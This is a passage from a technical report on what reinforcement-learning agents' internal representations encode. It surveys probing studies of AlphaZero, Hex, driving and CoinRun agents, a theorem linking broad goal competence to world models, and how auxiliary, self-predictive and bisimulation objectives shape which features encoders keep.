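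Stockfish's overall score for a position was hard to predict early in training, but after 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe on the tenth block had an $R^2$ above 0.75. Probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and their accuracy rose from block to block. Because the networks at different stages had the same architecture, the improvement during training shows that training made the concepts easier to read.

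In all 12 extreme cases where the probe overestimated Stockfish's score for White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search extends through exchanges of pieces. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for them.

Some concepts were readable only in part of the network. Probe accuracy for threats and piece imbalances peaked in an early block and then fell sharply. The network may have used these concepts in intermediate calculations and then discarded them or encoded them nonlinearly. Probing only the last layer would have missed much of this information.

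Probes based on human concepts can also miss what a network has learned by itself. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for new concepts in AlphaZero that didn't start from a human list. The researchers kept concepts they could teach to another AI agent and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They then tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn to apply these concepts by studying example positions.

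Lovering and colleagues probed for nine patterns that Hex players learn, using 2,500 artificial boards for each. One is the bridge, in which two pieces can be linked in two ways, so if the opponent blocks one, the player can use the other. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, which kept all the information on the board but destroyed its meaning in Hex. Probes did better on the real boards than on the rearranged ones for most patterns, though only slightly for patterns near the edges, which were easy to detect in either case.

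Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the agents could use the patterns, by building positions that an agent would lose unless it used them. The agents' play began to improve before probe accuracy did. They conclude that the search found the patterns first and that the network learned them as it learned to match the search. They did not test this explanation causally, but it suggests that the detailed search targets were important.

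Weihs and colleagues froze the image encoder trained on Cache and trained new output networks for other visual tasks. On six tasks with simulated images, the frozen encoder did as well as or better than an encoder trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. The table shows its results on real photographs, which it had never seen in training.

| Frozen encoder | Scene classification (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) | Overlap with true walkable area (higher is better) |
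|---|---|---|---|
| Cache agent | 19.6 | 0.311 | 0.523 |
| Trained to reconstruct simulated images | 9.2 | 0.408 | 0.366 |
| Navigation agent | 6.3 | 0.377 | 0.408 |
| Trained to name simulated objects | 2.3 | 0.390 | 0.317 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 41.1 | 0.270 | 0.605 |

Linear probes fitted to the agent's recurrent memory correctly identified whether an object was inside or behind a container 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 63.4 percent for the best alternative network. For the position of an object that had passed out of sight, the figures were 64 and 59.6 percent.

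### How many of these features are off-task?

Nearly all the features that Jaderberg and colleagues describe help an agent win. For example, a team can score only while its own flag is at its base, so an agent needs to know where both flags are. The artwork scattered on the maps' walls would be a better candidate for an off-task variable, although an agent could use it as a landmark.

In chess, Stockfish's score estimates which side is doing better, and AlphaZero's value head has to predict almost the same thing. A high $R^2$ for this score therefore shows that the network represents something complex, but not that it represents more than the task requires. The same is true of threats and checkmates, since they also affect the best move.

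Pálsson and Björnsson included one concept they expected to be irrelevant, having exactly five pawns on dark squares. Removing such positions from the training data lowered the program's rating by only 1.8 Elo points, within the margin of error, and the concept had the lowest probe accuracy of the six. The most important concept was having a queen when the opponent has none. Removing those positions lowered the rating by 31.6 points, and the concept had the highest probe accuracy.

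One would expect this pattern if training favours useful concepts, but the irrelevant concept may also be harder to read with a linear probe because it depends on a count being exactly five. The network learned from positions generated by another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, rather than from its own rewards.

In Hex, a dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it. The relevance of this concept changes during a game. In a close game, filling a dead cell wastes a turn and could be a mistake. But AlphaZero's training gives no bonus for winning quickly, so once a player's position is safely won, filling a dead cell is as good as any other winning move.

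Probes detected dead cells less well than most other patterns. At the end of training, the agents still made useless moves in 25 percent of the tests with dead cells or similar ones. Lovering and colleagues suggest that this is because a wasted move often doesn't hurt the agent's chance of winning. If so, the network represented dead cells about as well as it needed to win, but less well than a human player might want.

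To play cache, the agents need to judge depth, free space and whether one object is behind another. Classifying real photographs by type of scene is further from the task, so the encoder's success at it is the best evidence here of features beyond those needed to win. But Weihs and colleagues had also trained the encoder to predict images and actions, because reward was not enough, so the result is weak evidence of what reward alone can produce.

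### More scenes, better driving, less foresight

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) allows a comparison between driving networks trained on different amounts of the same task. Jeon, Kim and colleagues trained policies with PPO in simulated traffic based on recordings of real roads, using an objective they describe as closely tied to reaching a destination. They also trained policies to imitate human drivers.

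The linear probes predicted where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later, on an 8-by-8 grid around the policy's own car. The baseline was the same type of probe fitted to the policy's raw input, which already includes information such as each vehicle's speed. The table shows how much higher the F1 score was for probes on the PPO network than for the baseline, averaged over the grid squares, alongside driving results on unseen scenes.

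| Training scenes | Reached goal | Hit another vehicle | Probe gain, 1 second ahead | Probe gain, 4 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 9.1% | 0.049 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 88% | 6.0% | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| 5,000 | 86% | 4.0% | 0.064 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 2.3% | 0.056 | −0.008 |

The policy trained on the most scenes drove best, but a probe predicted other vehicles' positions four seconds ahead no better from that policy's network than from the raw input. The network still gave a gain of 0.277 over the raw input in predicting the policy's own position at the same horizon. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the network increasingly concentrated on the policy's own plan and on the near future.

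Training also grew from 100 million to 1 billion steps, so the number of scenes was not the only difference. The probes had more data too, which could have improved the raw-input baseline. There was no untrained network for comparison. A gain near zero doesn't show that the information was lost.

Other vehicles are sometimes relevant to the task. A car about to cut in affects the best action, while one far behind usually doesn't. As the number of scenes increased, the network's advantage over the raw input became more concentrated on vehicles that would soon be close. However, before the PPO policy's few collisions, the signal for the other vehicle became strong mainly in the last second, which was probably too late.

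To test whether these predictions affected planning, Jeon and colleagues changed the network's activations so that the probe predicted a different path for another vehicle. The policy's own predicted path changed appropriately in 37 of 58 cases. They read the policy's path with another probe, so the test shows that one internal representation influenced another. It doesn't show whether the car would have steered differently.

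### The diversity hypothesis

More varied training might still improve features in a different sense, by making the network represent objects instead of memorising situations. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposes this as the diversity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network tends to develop interpretable features at some level of abstraction if and only if its training data is diverse enough at that level. For example, a network would learn to recognise obstacles if they appeared in many different arrangements during training.

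They tested the idea on CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent must avoid enemies and other hazards to reach a coin at the end of each level. A program generates the levels, so researchers can choose how many an agent trains on. An agent trained on a few levels can memorise what to do in each, but one trained on thousands does better to learn what a dangerous object looks like.

Hilton and colleagues used PPO to train networks on different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000. They extracted eight features from each network by splitting its activations into recurring patterns. Two researchers then judged whether each feature was interpretable, meaning that it consistently responded to the same objects and its effect on the predicted value made sense. Networks trained on more levels tended to have a larger share of interpretable features and to succeed more often on unseen levels.

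In a network trained on 100 levels, many features responded to irrelevant background objects. The network's predicted value rose smoothly as the agent moved through a level, which suggests that it had memorised how long was left. The background had become a useful clue to the agent's progress, though it was unrelated to the hazards. Suau and colleagues found similar habits in agents that always took the same route.

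The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues consider the hypothesis far from proven. The results also concern how understandable the features were, not how many variables a probe could read. A feature for background scenery is off-task in CoinRun as a whole, so adding levels may have made the representation less general in this report's sense while making it more useful on new levels.

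Adding levels also adds variety only in the features that the level generator varies. Every CoinRun level ends with a coin, so an agent could succeed by heading for the end, and no number of such levels would force its network to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The agent would need that distinction if the coin were moved, or if it sometimes had to avoid the coin.

### What competence at many goals implies

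Changing an agent's goals has a different effect from changing its levels, because each goal can make new variables relevant. For example, *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, its choices reveal an approximate model of its environment.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can fully observe, and its rules don't change.
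- The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent can be given any goal made up of at most $n$ steps in sequence, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance.

Let $P$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

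$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

To estimate $P$, a researcher gives the agent a series of bets. In each bet, the agent has to return to $s$ and take action $a$ a total of $m$ times. It can succeed either by landing in $s'$ at most $k$ times or by landing there more than $k$ times. Its first action commits it to one of these options, so the researcher only needs to see that action. The researcher raises $k$ until the agent switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$". If $P$ is 0.3 and $m$ is 50, a perfect agent switches when $k$ is about 15, which gives the correct estimate of 15/50.

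The error bound follows from how bad a bet a competent agent can make. Let $X$ be the number of times the agent lands in $s'$. If it bets on "at most $k$", the competence assumption means that this option wins with probability at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. But $X$ averages $mP$ and has variance $mP(1-P)$, so it rarely falls far below $mP$. Cantelli's inequality, a standard limit on such deviations, implies that

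$$mP - k \le \sqrt{\frac{mP(1-P)}{1-\delta}}.$$

The same reasoning limits errors in the other direction. Each attempt uses two steps of the goal and the opening choice uses one, so $n = 2m + 1$. Dividing by $m$ and substituting gives the theorem's bound.

With $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. Longer goals therefore give a more accurate model, even if the agent is no more reliable. In experiments on small random environments, Richens and colleagues found that the recovered models improved as agents learned to handle longer goals, even when the agents failed completely at some of them.

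The theorem doesn't cover agents that only have one-step goals. To reach $s'$ on the next step, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead there. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that behaviour on such goals gives no useful bounds on any individual transition probability.

### From broad competence to general features

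A model that researchers can recover from an agent's behaviour may not be decodable from any of its layers, so this theorem does not show that broad training produces general representations. For example, an agent could look up its actions in an enormous table with one entry for each combination of state and goal. If the entries were good enough, researchers could recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's bets, but the agent would have no hidden layers to probe.

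A neural network can store the same information across its weights. The probability that a given action succeeds in a given state never changes, so the network does not have to represent it as an activation that varies from step to step. Similarly, the blind navigation agents trained in a single house seem to have stored its layout in their weights. For any one state and goal, the network's activations only have to contain enough information to choose the next action.

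The converse inference also fails, because no bet would reveal a variable that can be decoded from the activations but never affects what the agent does. A claim about general features therefore needs evidence from the activations.

The theorem also assumes that the goals can refer to any state, so they cover every variable that distinguishes one state from another. As with sufficiency for a set of rewards, an agent whose goals never depended on some variable could ignore it and still be perfectly competent.

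AlphaZero plans many moves ahead, but it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because its goal is always to win. A researcher can't give it another goal, such as betting on how often a knight will reach a certain square. A simpler explanation for its rich representation is that winning at chess depends on a huge number of distinctions between positions. A representation that is merely sufficient for winning can therefore be very large, even though the result of a game may be only one bit.

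A harder game and a broader set of tasks can both lead to more decodable concepts, but they have different implications for reuse. Suppose AlphaZero also had to play a version of chess in which a player wins by losing all their pieces. It would have to evaluate captures differently and draw some distinctions that don't matter in ordinary chess. But if whether a player has exactly five pawns on dark squares didn't matter in either game, perfect play at both would not require the network to represent it.

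## Auxiliary tasks and other representation-learning objectives

An auxiliary task is an extra prediction or control problem that shares the policy's encoder. The encoder has to keep whatever information the extra problem depends on, even if the reward doesn't require it. For example, an auxiliary task can make a chess network represent whether a player has exactly five pawns on dark squares. The information a network keeps beyond what its reward requires therefore depends heavily on the auxiliary task its designers chose.

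### A second loss at the fruit stall

Training with auxiliary tasks minimises a weighted sum of losses on the same weights $\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta).$$

Each auxiliary loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ usually has its own head, and $\lambda_i$ is its weight in the total loss. The encoder receives the sum of the weighted gradients from all the heads.

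Suppose the auxiliary task at the fruit stall is to predict tomorrow's tray colour, which is always the same as today's. Let $c$ indicate whether the tray is red, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. An encoder weight $w$ turns it into a feature $wc$, which the policy head ignores. An auxiliary head multiplies the feature by $u$ to predict $c$. With weight decay of strength $\delta$, the part of the loss that involves this feature is

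$$\frac{\lambda}{2}(1-uw)^2 + \frac{\delta}{2}(u^2 + w^2).$$

Without the auxiliary task, $\lambda$ is 0 and decay shrinks $w$ to zero. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\delta$, training settles at $w^2 = 1 - \delta/\lambda$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight stays at about 0.95 and a probe can easily read the colour. With $\lambda = 0.005$, which is below $\delta$, $w$ shrinks to zero and the feature disappears.

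Too large a weight $\lambda$ on the auxiliary loss can also make the encoder lose a feature the task needs. Suppose the encoder has room for only one linear feature, the main task requires separating edible from poisonous fruit, and the auxiliary task is to predict the fruit's colour. If both losses are squared errors on uncorrelated variables with variance 1, a feature for edibility leaves a total loss of $\lambda$ and a feature for colour leaves a total loss of 1. Minimising the total loss therefore selects colour once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, and the policy can no longer distinguish edible from poisonous fruit.

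Auxiliary tasks can help even a small network, since what they train it to predict may also be useful for the main task. *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* reports that predictive objectives improved and stabilised learning, particularly in networks with limited resources.

### What each target requires

*Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (Lange et al., 2023) lists common auxiliary targets, including the next reward, the next observation, the current observation and the action taken between two observations. The table applies these and three other targets to the stall. For each target, it shows the least information an encoder must keep from the day-one observation to do as well as possible.

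| Auxiliary target | What the encoder has to keep | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Next reward, given the action | whether the fruit is A, B or poisonous | 1.5 |
| Next observation | tray colour, and whether the fruit is D | 3.13 |
| Current observation (reconstruction) | fruit and tray colour | 4.32 |
| Action, given two consecutive observations (inverse dynamics) | nothing, because eating doesn't affect the next day | 0 |
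| Number of red trays over both days | whether the tray is red | 0.72 |
| Which altered image comes from the same observation (contrastive learning) | fruit and tray colour, unless the alterations hide them | up to 4.32 |
| The encoder's own next output (latent self-prediction) | nothing, because a constant output predicts itself | 0 |

These are minimums. A real network may keep more, and with a small $\lambda$ it may keep less.

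### Controlling pixels and predicting rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, an actor-critic agent with memory trained on three added auxiliary tasks.

The pixel control task divided the screen into a 20-by-20 grid and trained the network to estimate how much the agent could change the pixels in each cell. This added 400 Q-learning problems, whose policies the agent never followed. For reward prediction, the network took three consecutive frames and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Half of the training examples came from moments just before a reward, even when rewards were rare. This skewed sample couldn't bias the policy or the value estimates directly, because the reward predictor was used only to shape features. The third task was extra value learning on recent experience.

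On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game, UNREAL averaged 87 percent of an expert human's score, compared with 54 percent for the original agent. It matched the original agent's best score in about a tenth as many steps. These averages cover only the best three runs at each point in training, but UNREAL was also less sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control with two simpler tasks that use the same pixels. Predicting how the pixels would change worked less well than learning to control them, and reconstructing the image worked worst. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than using no auxiliary task.

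The UNREAL paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), suggests that reconstruction puts too much emphasis on irrelevant parts of the image. In the 3D environment Labyrinth, the walls and floors shimmer and pulse, while rewarding objects are rarely in view. If every pixel counts equally, an apple that covers 20 pixels of an 84-by-84 image gets less than 0.3 percent of the weight in the loss. The review *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes the loss as the main flaw of reconstruction methods. But the UNREAL experiments measured scores, not features, so they don't show which variables each auxiliary task preserved in the representation.

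### Depth and familiar places

Auxiliary targets can also come from knowledge of what a task needs. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained maze agents to predict depth (the distance to visible surfaces) and detect loop closures (returns to a place visited earlier in the episode). The depth target was a coarse map of 4 by 16 points, each in one of eight distance bands. The loop-closure target was 1 if the agent was close to an earlier position and had been far from it in between.

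Both tasks sped up learning on most mazes. Agents that predicted depth from their memory layer reached human level in two mazes with fixed goals, and 91 and 59 percent of human scores in two where the goal moved between episodes. Predicting depth helped more than receiving it as an extra input, even though the input gives the agent the same information directly. This suggests the benefit came from training the encoder to extract depth from colour images.

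Mirowski and colleagues also decoded the agents' positions from their activations. In a small maze with a fixed goal, decoding accuracy was 88.6 percent for the best plain recurrent agent and 95.4 percent for the best agent with depth prediction. In the I-maze, where the goal is in one of four alcoves, accuracy was lower with depth prediction (62.3 percent, compared with 87.8 percent without it), but the agent's score was higher (269, compared with 203). Remembering the right alcove may matter more there than knowing one's exact position. The agents with depth prediction also had an extra memory layer and received their own velocity as an input, so neither difference in accuracy can be attributed to the auxiliary task alone.

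### Many questions about the future

A general value function extends an ordinary value function to signals other than reward. *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes its three parts: a policy, a signal to add up (the cumulant), and a continuation function, which sets how much later steps count and when the sum ends. If the cumulant at the stall is 1 whenever the tray is red, the total is 2 from a red tray and 0 from any other. Pixel control also uses cumulants, but it learns to maximise each one instead of predicting it under a given policy.

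This flexibility leaves designers with a very large number of tasks to choose from. The same paper describes the results to date as mixed, with substantial improvements in some cases and marginal ones in others. *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (2022) studies agents that learn many such predictions at once and choose their actions to gather useful data for them. The agent earns a reward when new data causes a lot of learning, which can be measured by how much the weights change.

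Proto-value networks, a method from 2023, use a large set of random cumulants. Each is an indicator for a set of states, so its value function predicts how often the agent will visit that set, with later visits counting for less. These predictions are useful for more than one reward because of how values add up. If $M(s,s')$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ starting from $s$, then for any reward $r$ that depends only on the state,

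$$V_r(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\, r(s').$$

A network that predicted visits to every state could therefore give the value of any such reward with a new linear head, but only for the policy whose visits it predicts. A new reward usually calls for a new policy, which visits different states.

### Contrastive learning and self-prediction

Contrastive methods train an encoder to recognise which inputs belong together. One well-known example, CURL, takes two random crops of the same screens. Let $q$ be the features of one crop, $k_+$ the features of the other, and $k_i$ the features of every candidate, including crops of unrelated screens. The loss is

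$$-\log \frac{\exp(q^\top W k_+)}{\sum_i \exp(q^\top W k_i)},$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix. The loss falls when the matching pair scores higher than the mismatched ones. If the match scores 3 and three other candidates score 0, the encoder gives the match a probability of 0.87.

The choice of alterations determines what the encoder can discard. Cropping preserves the colour of a tray, so colour helps identify which crops match. If the designer also changed the colours at random, colour would be misleading and training would push the encoder to ignore it. Echchahed and Castro note that matching pairs can also be chosen by closeness in time, in which case the encoder has to keep variables that persist between moments.

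Latent self-prediction doesn't need unrelated examples. The encoder $\phi$ turns each observation into features, and a second network $f$ predicts the next features from the current ones and the action:

$$\big\lVert f(\phi(o_t), a_t) - \bar{\phi}(o_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2.$$

The bar means that training treats the target as fixed. A prominent version, self-predictive representations (SPR), predicts several steps ahead and takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Because SPR doesn't have to reconstruct images, its encoder can leave out details that don't help predict its own features.

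In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), self-prediction was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper suggests that self-prediction helps a critic retain information when rewards aren't informative.

*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) combines self-prediction with prediction of the next observation. It places a small adapter network between the shared features and the self-prediction target, so that self-prediction constrains the shared features less directly. A probe could give different results before and after the adapter.

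### The patterns that prediction favours

Predictive objectives tend to favour variables that change slowly. Suppose, for example, that an agent lives in a house with two rooms and moves to the other room with probability 0.05 at each step. Let a pattern have the value +1 in the first room and −1 in the second. From the first room, its expected value at the next step is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and from the second it is −0.9. In expectation, one step multiplies the pattern by 0.9, so the pattern is an eigenvector of the transition matrix $P$ with eigenvalue 0.9.

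A lamp that switches between on and off with probability 0.25 has an eigenvalue of 0.5, and a picture on a wall screen that changes with probability 0.01 has an eigenvalue of 0.98. The spectrum of $P$ is the collection of its eigenvalues.

Lyle and Rowland analysed an agent with a large number of auxiliary heads, each predicting the value of a different random reward. If the heads' weights are random and stay fixed, the features converge to

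$$\Phi_\infty = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} Z,$$

where $Z$ is random noise. The matrix $(I - \gamma P)^{-1}$ multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it multiplies the lamp pattern by 2, the room pattern by 9 and the screen pattern by 34. All three remain in the features, but the slowest one dominates, even if neither the screen nor the lamp ever affects reward.

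The random rewards give the features nonzero values to settle at. When every head predicts the same real reward and the agent never receives it, the features shrink towards zero, as they did in some of the Montezuma's Revenge agents. Lyle and Rowland tested this on a handful of Atari games by adding random-reward heads to a version of DQN. The agents generally did well where rewards were rare, especially in Montezuma's Revenge. They also improved in games with frequent rewards, which the theory had not predicted, though learning was unstable in Seaquest.

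The same analysis suggests that varied auxiliary tasks don't guarantee varied features. If the heads predict values under several policies or discount factors, the features evolve as if there were a single average policy or discount factor. Initializing the heads for different tasks in separate directions of the feature space avoids this.

Fixing the heads is a strong simplification. When Lyle and Rowland also trained the heads in a small four-room gridworld, one feature soon resembled a smooth pattern but later became jagged, changing sign between neighbouring squares. *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (2023) analyses features and heads that learn together. It finds that bootstrapped value learning can recover the spectrum of $P$ under certain assumptions about rewards and transitions, and concludes that predicting random value functions is a principled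 auxiliary task.

### Why self-prediction needs help

Latent self-prediction has an obvious flaw, which Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, take as their starting point: constant features minimise its loss. Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, use a linear model that shows how training can avoid this. Suppose the predictor $F$ learns much faster than the features $\Phi$ and so is always the best one available. With fixed targets, the features then change as

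$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \big(I - \Phi(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top\big) P \Phi F^\top.$$

The large bracket removes any part of a change that the current features could already express, so each change is at right angles to all of them. This keeps $\Phi^\top\Phi$ constant, so the features can rotate towards new patterns but can't shrink to zero or become copies of each other.

They rotate towards the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, at least when all eigenvalues are positive. Reconstruction, which in this study means predicting the next observation through a decoder, finds the top singular vectors of $P$, the patterns that capture the most about the next observation.

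The two sets are the same if each transition is as likely as its reverse, but otherwise they can differ. In the fruit stall example, knowing that today's fruit is D helps to predict tomorrow's fruit, so a feature for D is useful for reconstruction. But D never appears on day two, so the feature doesn't help to predict its own next value.

Singular vectors are the best small set of features if the reward could be anything, so reconstruction should do better than self-prediction when it is the encoder's only training signal. The ranking reverses when value learning also trains the encoder. Suppose an encoder in the two-room house can learn only one feature besides a constant, and the reward depends on the room. Self-prediction alone picks the wall screen, which has the largest eigenvalue. But a room feature's current value perfectly predicts its expected next value, so once value learning has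 found that feature, self-prediction has no error to correct.

Reconstruction does have an error to correct. In this example, leaving out the screen raises the reconstruction loss by $0.98^2 = 0.96$, and leaving out the room raises it by $0.9^2 = 0.81$, in the same units, so the loss keeps pulling the feature towards the screen. Voelcker and colleagues state that the combined loss can't reach the lowest value error when the patterns the reward depends on are outside the top singular vectors. This seems too strong, because in the house example a room feature is also a stationary point of the reconstruction loss, and a value loss with enough weight could keep the feature there. The two losses still conflict, and the conflict gets worse as distractors become more predictable.

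### Tests in small games

Voelcker and colleagues tested these predictions with DQN on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, using 30 runs per condition. As an auxiliary task, self-prediction beat reconstruction in three of the five games. When neither rewards nor values trained the encoder, reconstruction did much better, and self-prediction learned no relevant features in several games. Seaquest, which has the rarest rewards, was a partial exception, because reconstruction did far better there on its own than when combined with value learning.

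The results with distractors fit the theory less well. The researchers added either random noise or two copies of another game, Freeway, played with random actions. With noise, which has no predictable structure, self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. With the copies of Freeway, no method had a clear advantage, and several failed to learn at all. So a changing but predictable background was still a problem even for self-prediction, the objective that theory favours.

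The theory also implies that scrambling the observations with an invertible linear transformation shouldn't affect self-prediction. In practice, multiplying the screen by a random binary matrix hurt every method, though self-prediction recovered more of the lost performance than the other methods in Seaquest and Freeway. Part of the drop may come from the networks' convolutional layers, which rely on neighbouring pixels being related.

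### Which predictions are enough to act on

The spectral theory concerns which features a small encoder learns first. Rakelly and colleagues ask a different question: if an encoder has enough capacity and maximises its objective perfectly, can an agent always act optimally using the result? They compare three objectives, each of which maximises a form of mutual information:

- forward information, $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$, which is how well the current features and action predict the next features;
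- state-only information, $I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t)$, which leaves out the action;
- inverse information, $I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$, which is how well two sets of features reveal the action between them.

Forward information is the form of prediction described earlier as sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state. The other two objectives can merge states that need different actions.

A four-state example, adapted from theirs, shows how this happens. Two junctions each lead to the same two rooms, one of which contains a reward. At junction 1, left leads to the reward and right to the empty room. At junction 2, the directions are swapped. From either room, left leads to junction 1 and right to junction 2. The agent gathers data by acting at random, so it visits all four states equally often.

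| Representation | State-only | Forward | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four states separate | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Junctions merged | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

When the states are separate, the next state carries 2 bits of information, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains if the action is unknown. Merging the junctions lowers these to 1.5 bits and 0.5 bits, so the state-only score stays at 1 bit. But an agent that can't tell the junctions apart can only guess which way the reward is. In Rakelly and colleagues' version, an agent using the merged representation achieved half the optimal return.

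The inverse objective rules out this merge but permits others, because it doesn't require the features to encode anything outside the agent's control, such as the colour of a traffic light. Requiring the features to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't solve the problem, because two states can have the same reward now but require different actions to reach a reward later.

To test whether these failures occur in real encoders, the researchers trained encoders on 50,000 random steps of a simple video game, froze them, and then trained a policy on their features. In the game, a paddle moves left or right to catch falling fruit. Encoders trained on the inverse objective captured the fruit's position poorly, and agents using them learned more slowly and earned less reward. In another version, the paddle had a gripper that the agent had to open to catch the fruit. A single action sets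 the gripper, so its current state doesn't help predict its future state unless one knows the action. A decoder using the state-only encoder's features did no better than chance at telling whether the gripper was open.

Forward information worked in both games, at least as well as training the encoder on reward alone. It still worked when ten random coloured circles appeared in the background at every step, while ordinary training from images did poorly and the weaknesses of the other objectives became more obvious. A forward encoder could ignore the circles because they were unpredictable from one step to the next. It would have to encode a predictable distractor, though, because the objective rewards predictable information whether or not it is relevant.

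Sometimes it helps that an objective doesn't reward encoding what the agent can't control. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) studies models that watch video and infer a code for the action between two frames. In a linear version, when outside noise was strong, the code represented the noise instead of the action. Training the code to predict the true action on 1 percent of the data made it represent actions again. These models aren't reinforcement-learning policies, but the same action-prediction loss could help keep an encoder from representing background motion.

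### Objectives that discard

Metric-based methods aim for something closer to a minimal representation. They define how different two states are for the purposes of the task, and then train the encoder so that the distance between feature vectors matches. Deep bisimulation for control (DBC) uses a graded form of bisimulation, in which the distance between two states under the current policy is

$$d(s_1,s_2) = |r_1 - r_2| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s_1), P(\cdot \mid s_2)\big).$$

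$W_d$ is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution over next states into the other.

For an agent that acts optimally at the stall, with no discounting, fruits A and B are 2 apart on day one because their rewards are 1 and 3 and they lead to the same future. C and D are 0.67 apart, only because their futures differ. A red tray and a blue tray with the same fruit are 0 apart. An encoder that matched these distances would keep the four fruits separate and discard tray colour.

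MICo replaces the Wasserstein distance with the average distance between randomly sampled next states, which is easier to estimate. As a result, a state can be a positive distance from itself. For C on day one, this distance is 1, because two samples of tomorrow's fruit can differ.

These objectives can ignore the wall screen in the two-room house no matter how predictable it is. Their weakness is that they depend on reward to define relevance. If the agent has not yet found any reward, the formula sets the distance between two states to just $\gamma$ times the distance between their successors. Each round of fitting then shrinks every distance by at least that factor, until all states look the same. An encoder that has discarded tray colour also can't adapt if the reward later depends on that colour.

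An objective that discards information based on value can also keep information that the policy would perform better without. In the Procgen experiments, for example, MICo increased the amount of information about the level in the actor's representation.

Objectives that keep information, such as prediction and reconstruction, provide a training signal without any reward and can preserve tray colour for later use. However, they use capacity to represent every distractor they can predict, and they can miss a small but important object because it contributes so little to the loss.

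### Asking a predictive agent questions

An auxiliary task can raise an agent's score by helping it learn the features it needs for reward, so a higher score doesn't show that the agent's representation became more general. Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) tested for general features more directly in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*. They placed agents in a simulated L-shaped room with objects of up to 50 shapes and 10 colours, and rewarded them for visiting each object. An agent needs to find objects to earn this reward, but it rarely needs to know their colours or count them.

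Some agents had an auxiliary network that used the agent's memory and its planned actions to simulate what would happen next. One version was trained to pick out the true future observation from false ones, a form of contrastive learning. The other, SimCore, learned to predict future observations directly. Agents with no predictive loss served as a comparison.

The probe was a recurrent network that started from the agent's memory, took a question such as "What is the color of the chair near the table?" as input, and output a one-word answer. Its gradients never reached the agent. The researchers scored answers at the end of each 30-second episode, when the object might have been out of sight for some time. Shapes, colours and positions changed in every episode, so the probe couldn't learn the answers in advance.

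Das and colleagues found that agents trained to predict what they would see could encode facts about objects, properties and spatial relations. A probe trained to answer questions from the agents' memory could also answer questions about combinations of shape and colour missing from its training questions, which suggests that the memory represented the two properties partly separately. This is some of the best evidence that an auxiliary loss can add off-task variables. However, the probe was a nonlinear network, so its correct answers don't show that the policy could easily use the information.

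A prediction loss adds to a representation only the information that its target depends on. In the hidden-automata experiments, predicting a signal that occasionally revealed the state helped networks track it, but predicting random symbols did not.

### Place and direction in a water maze

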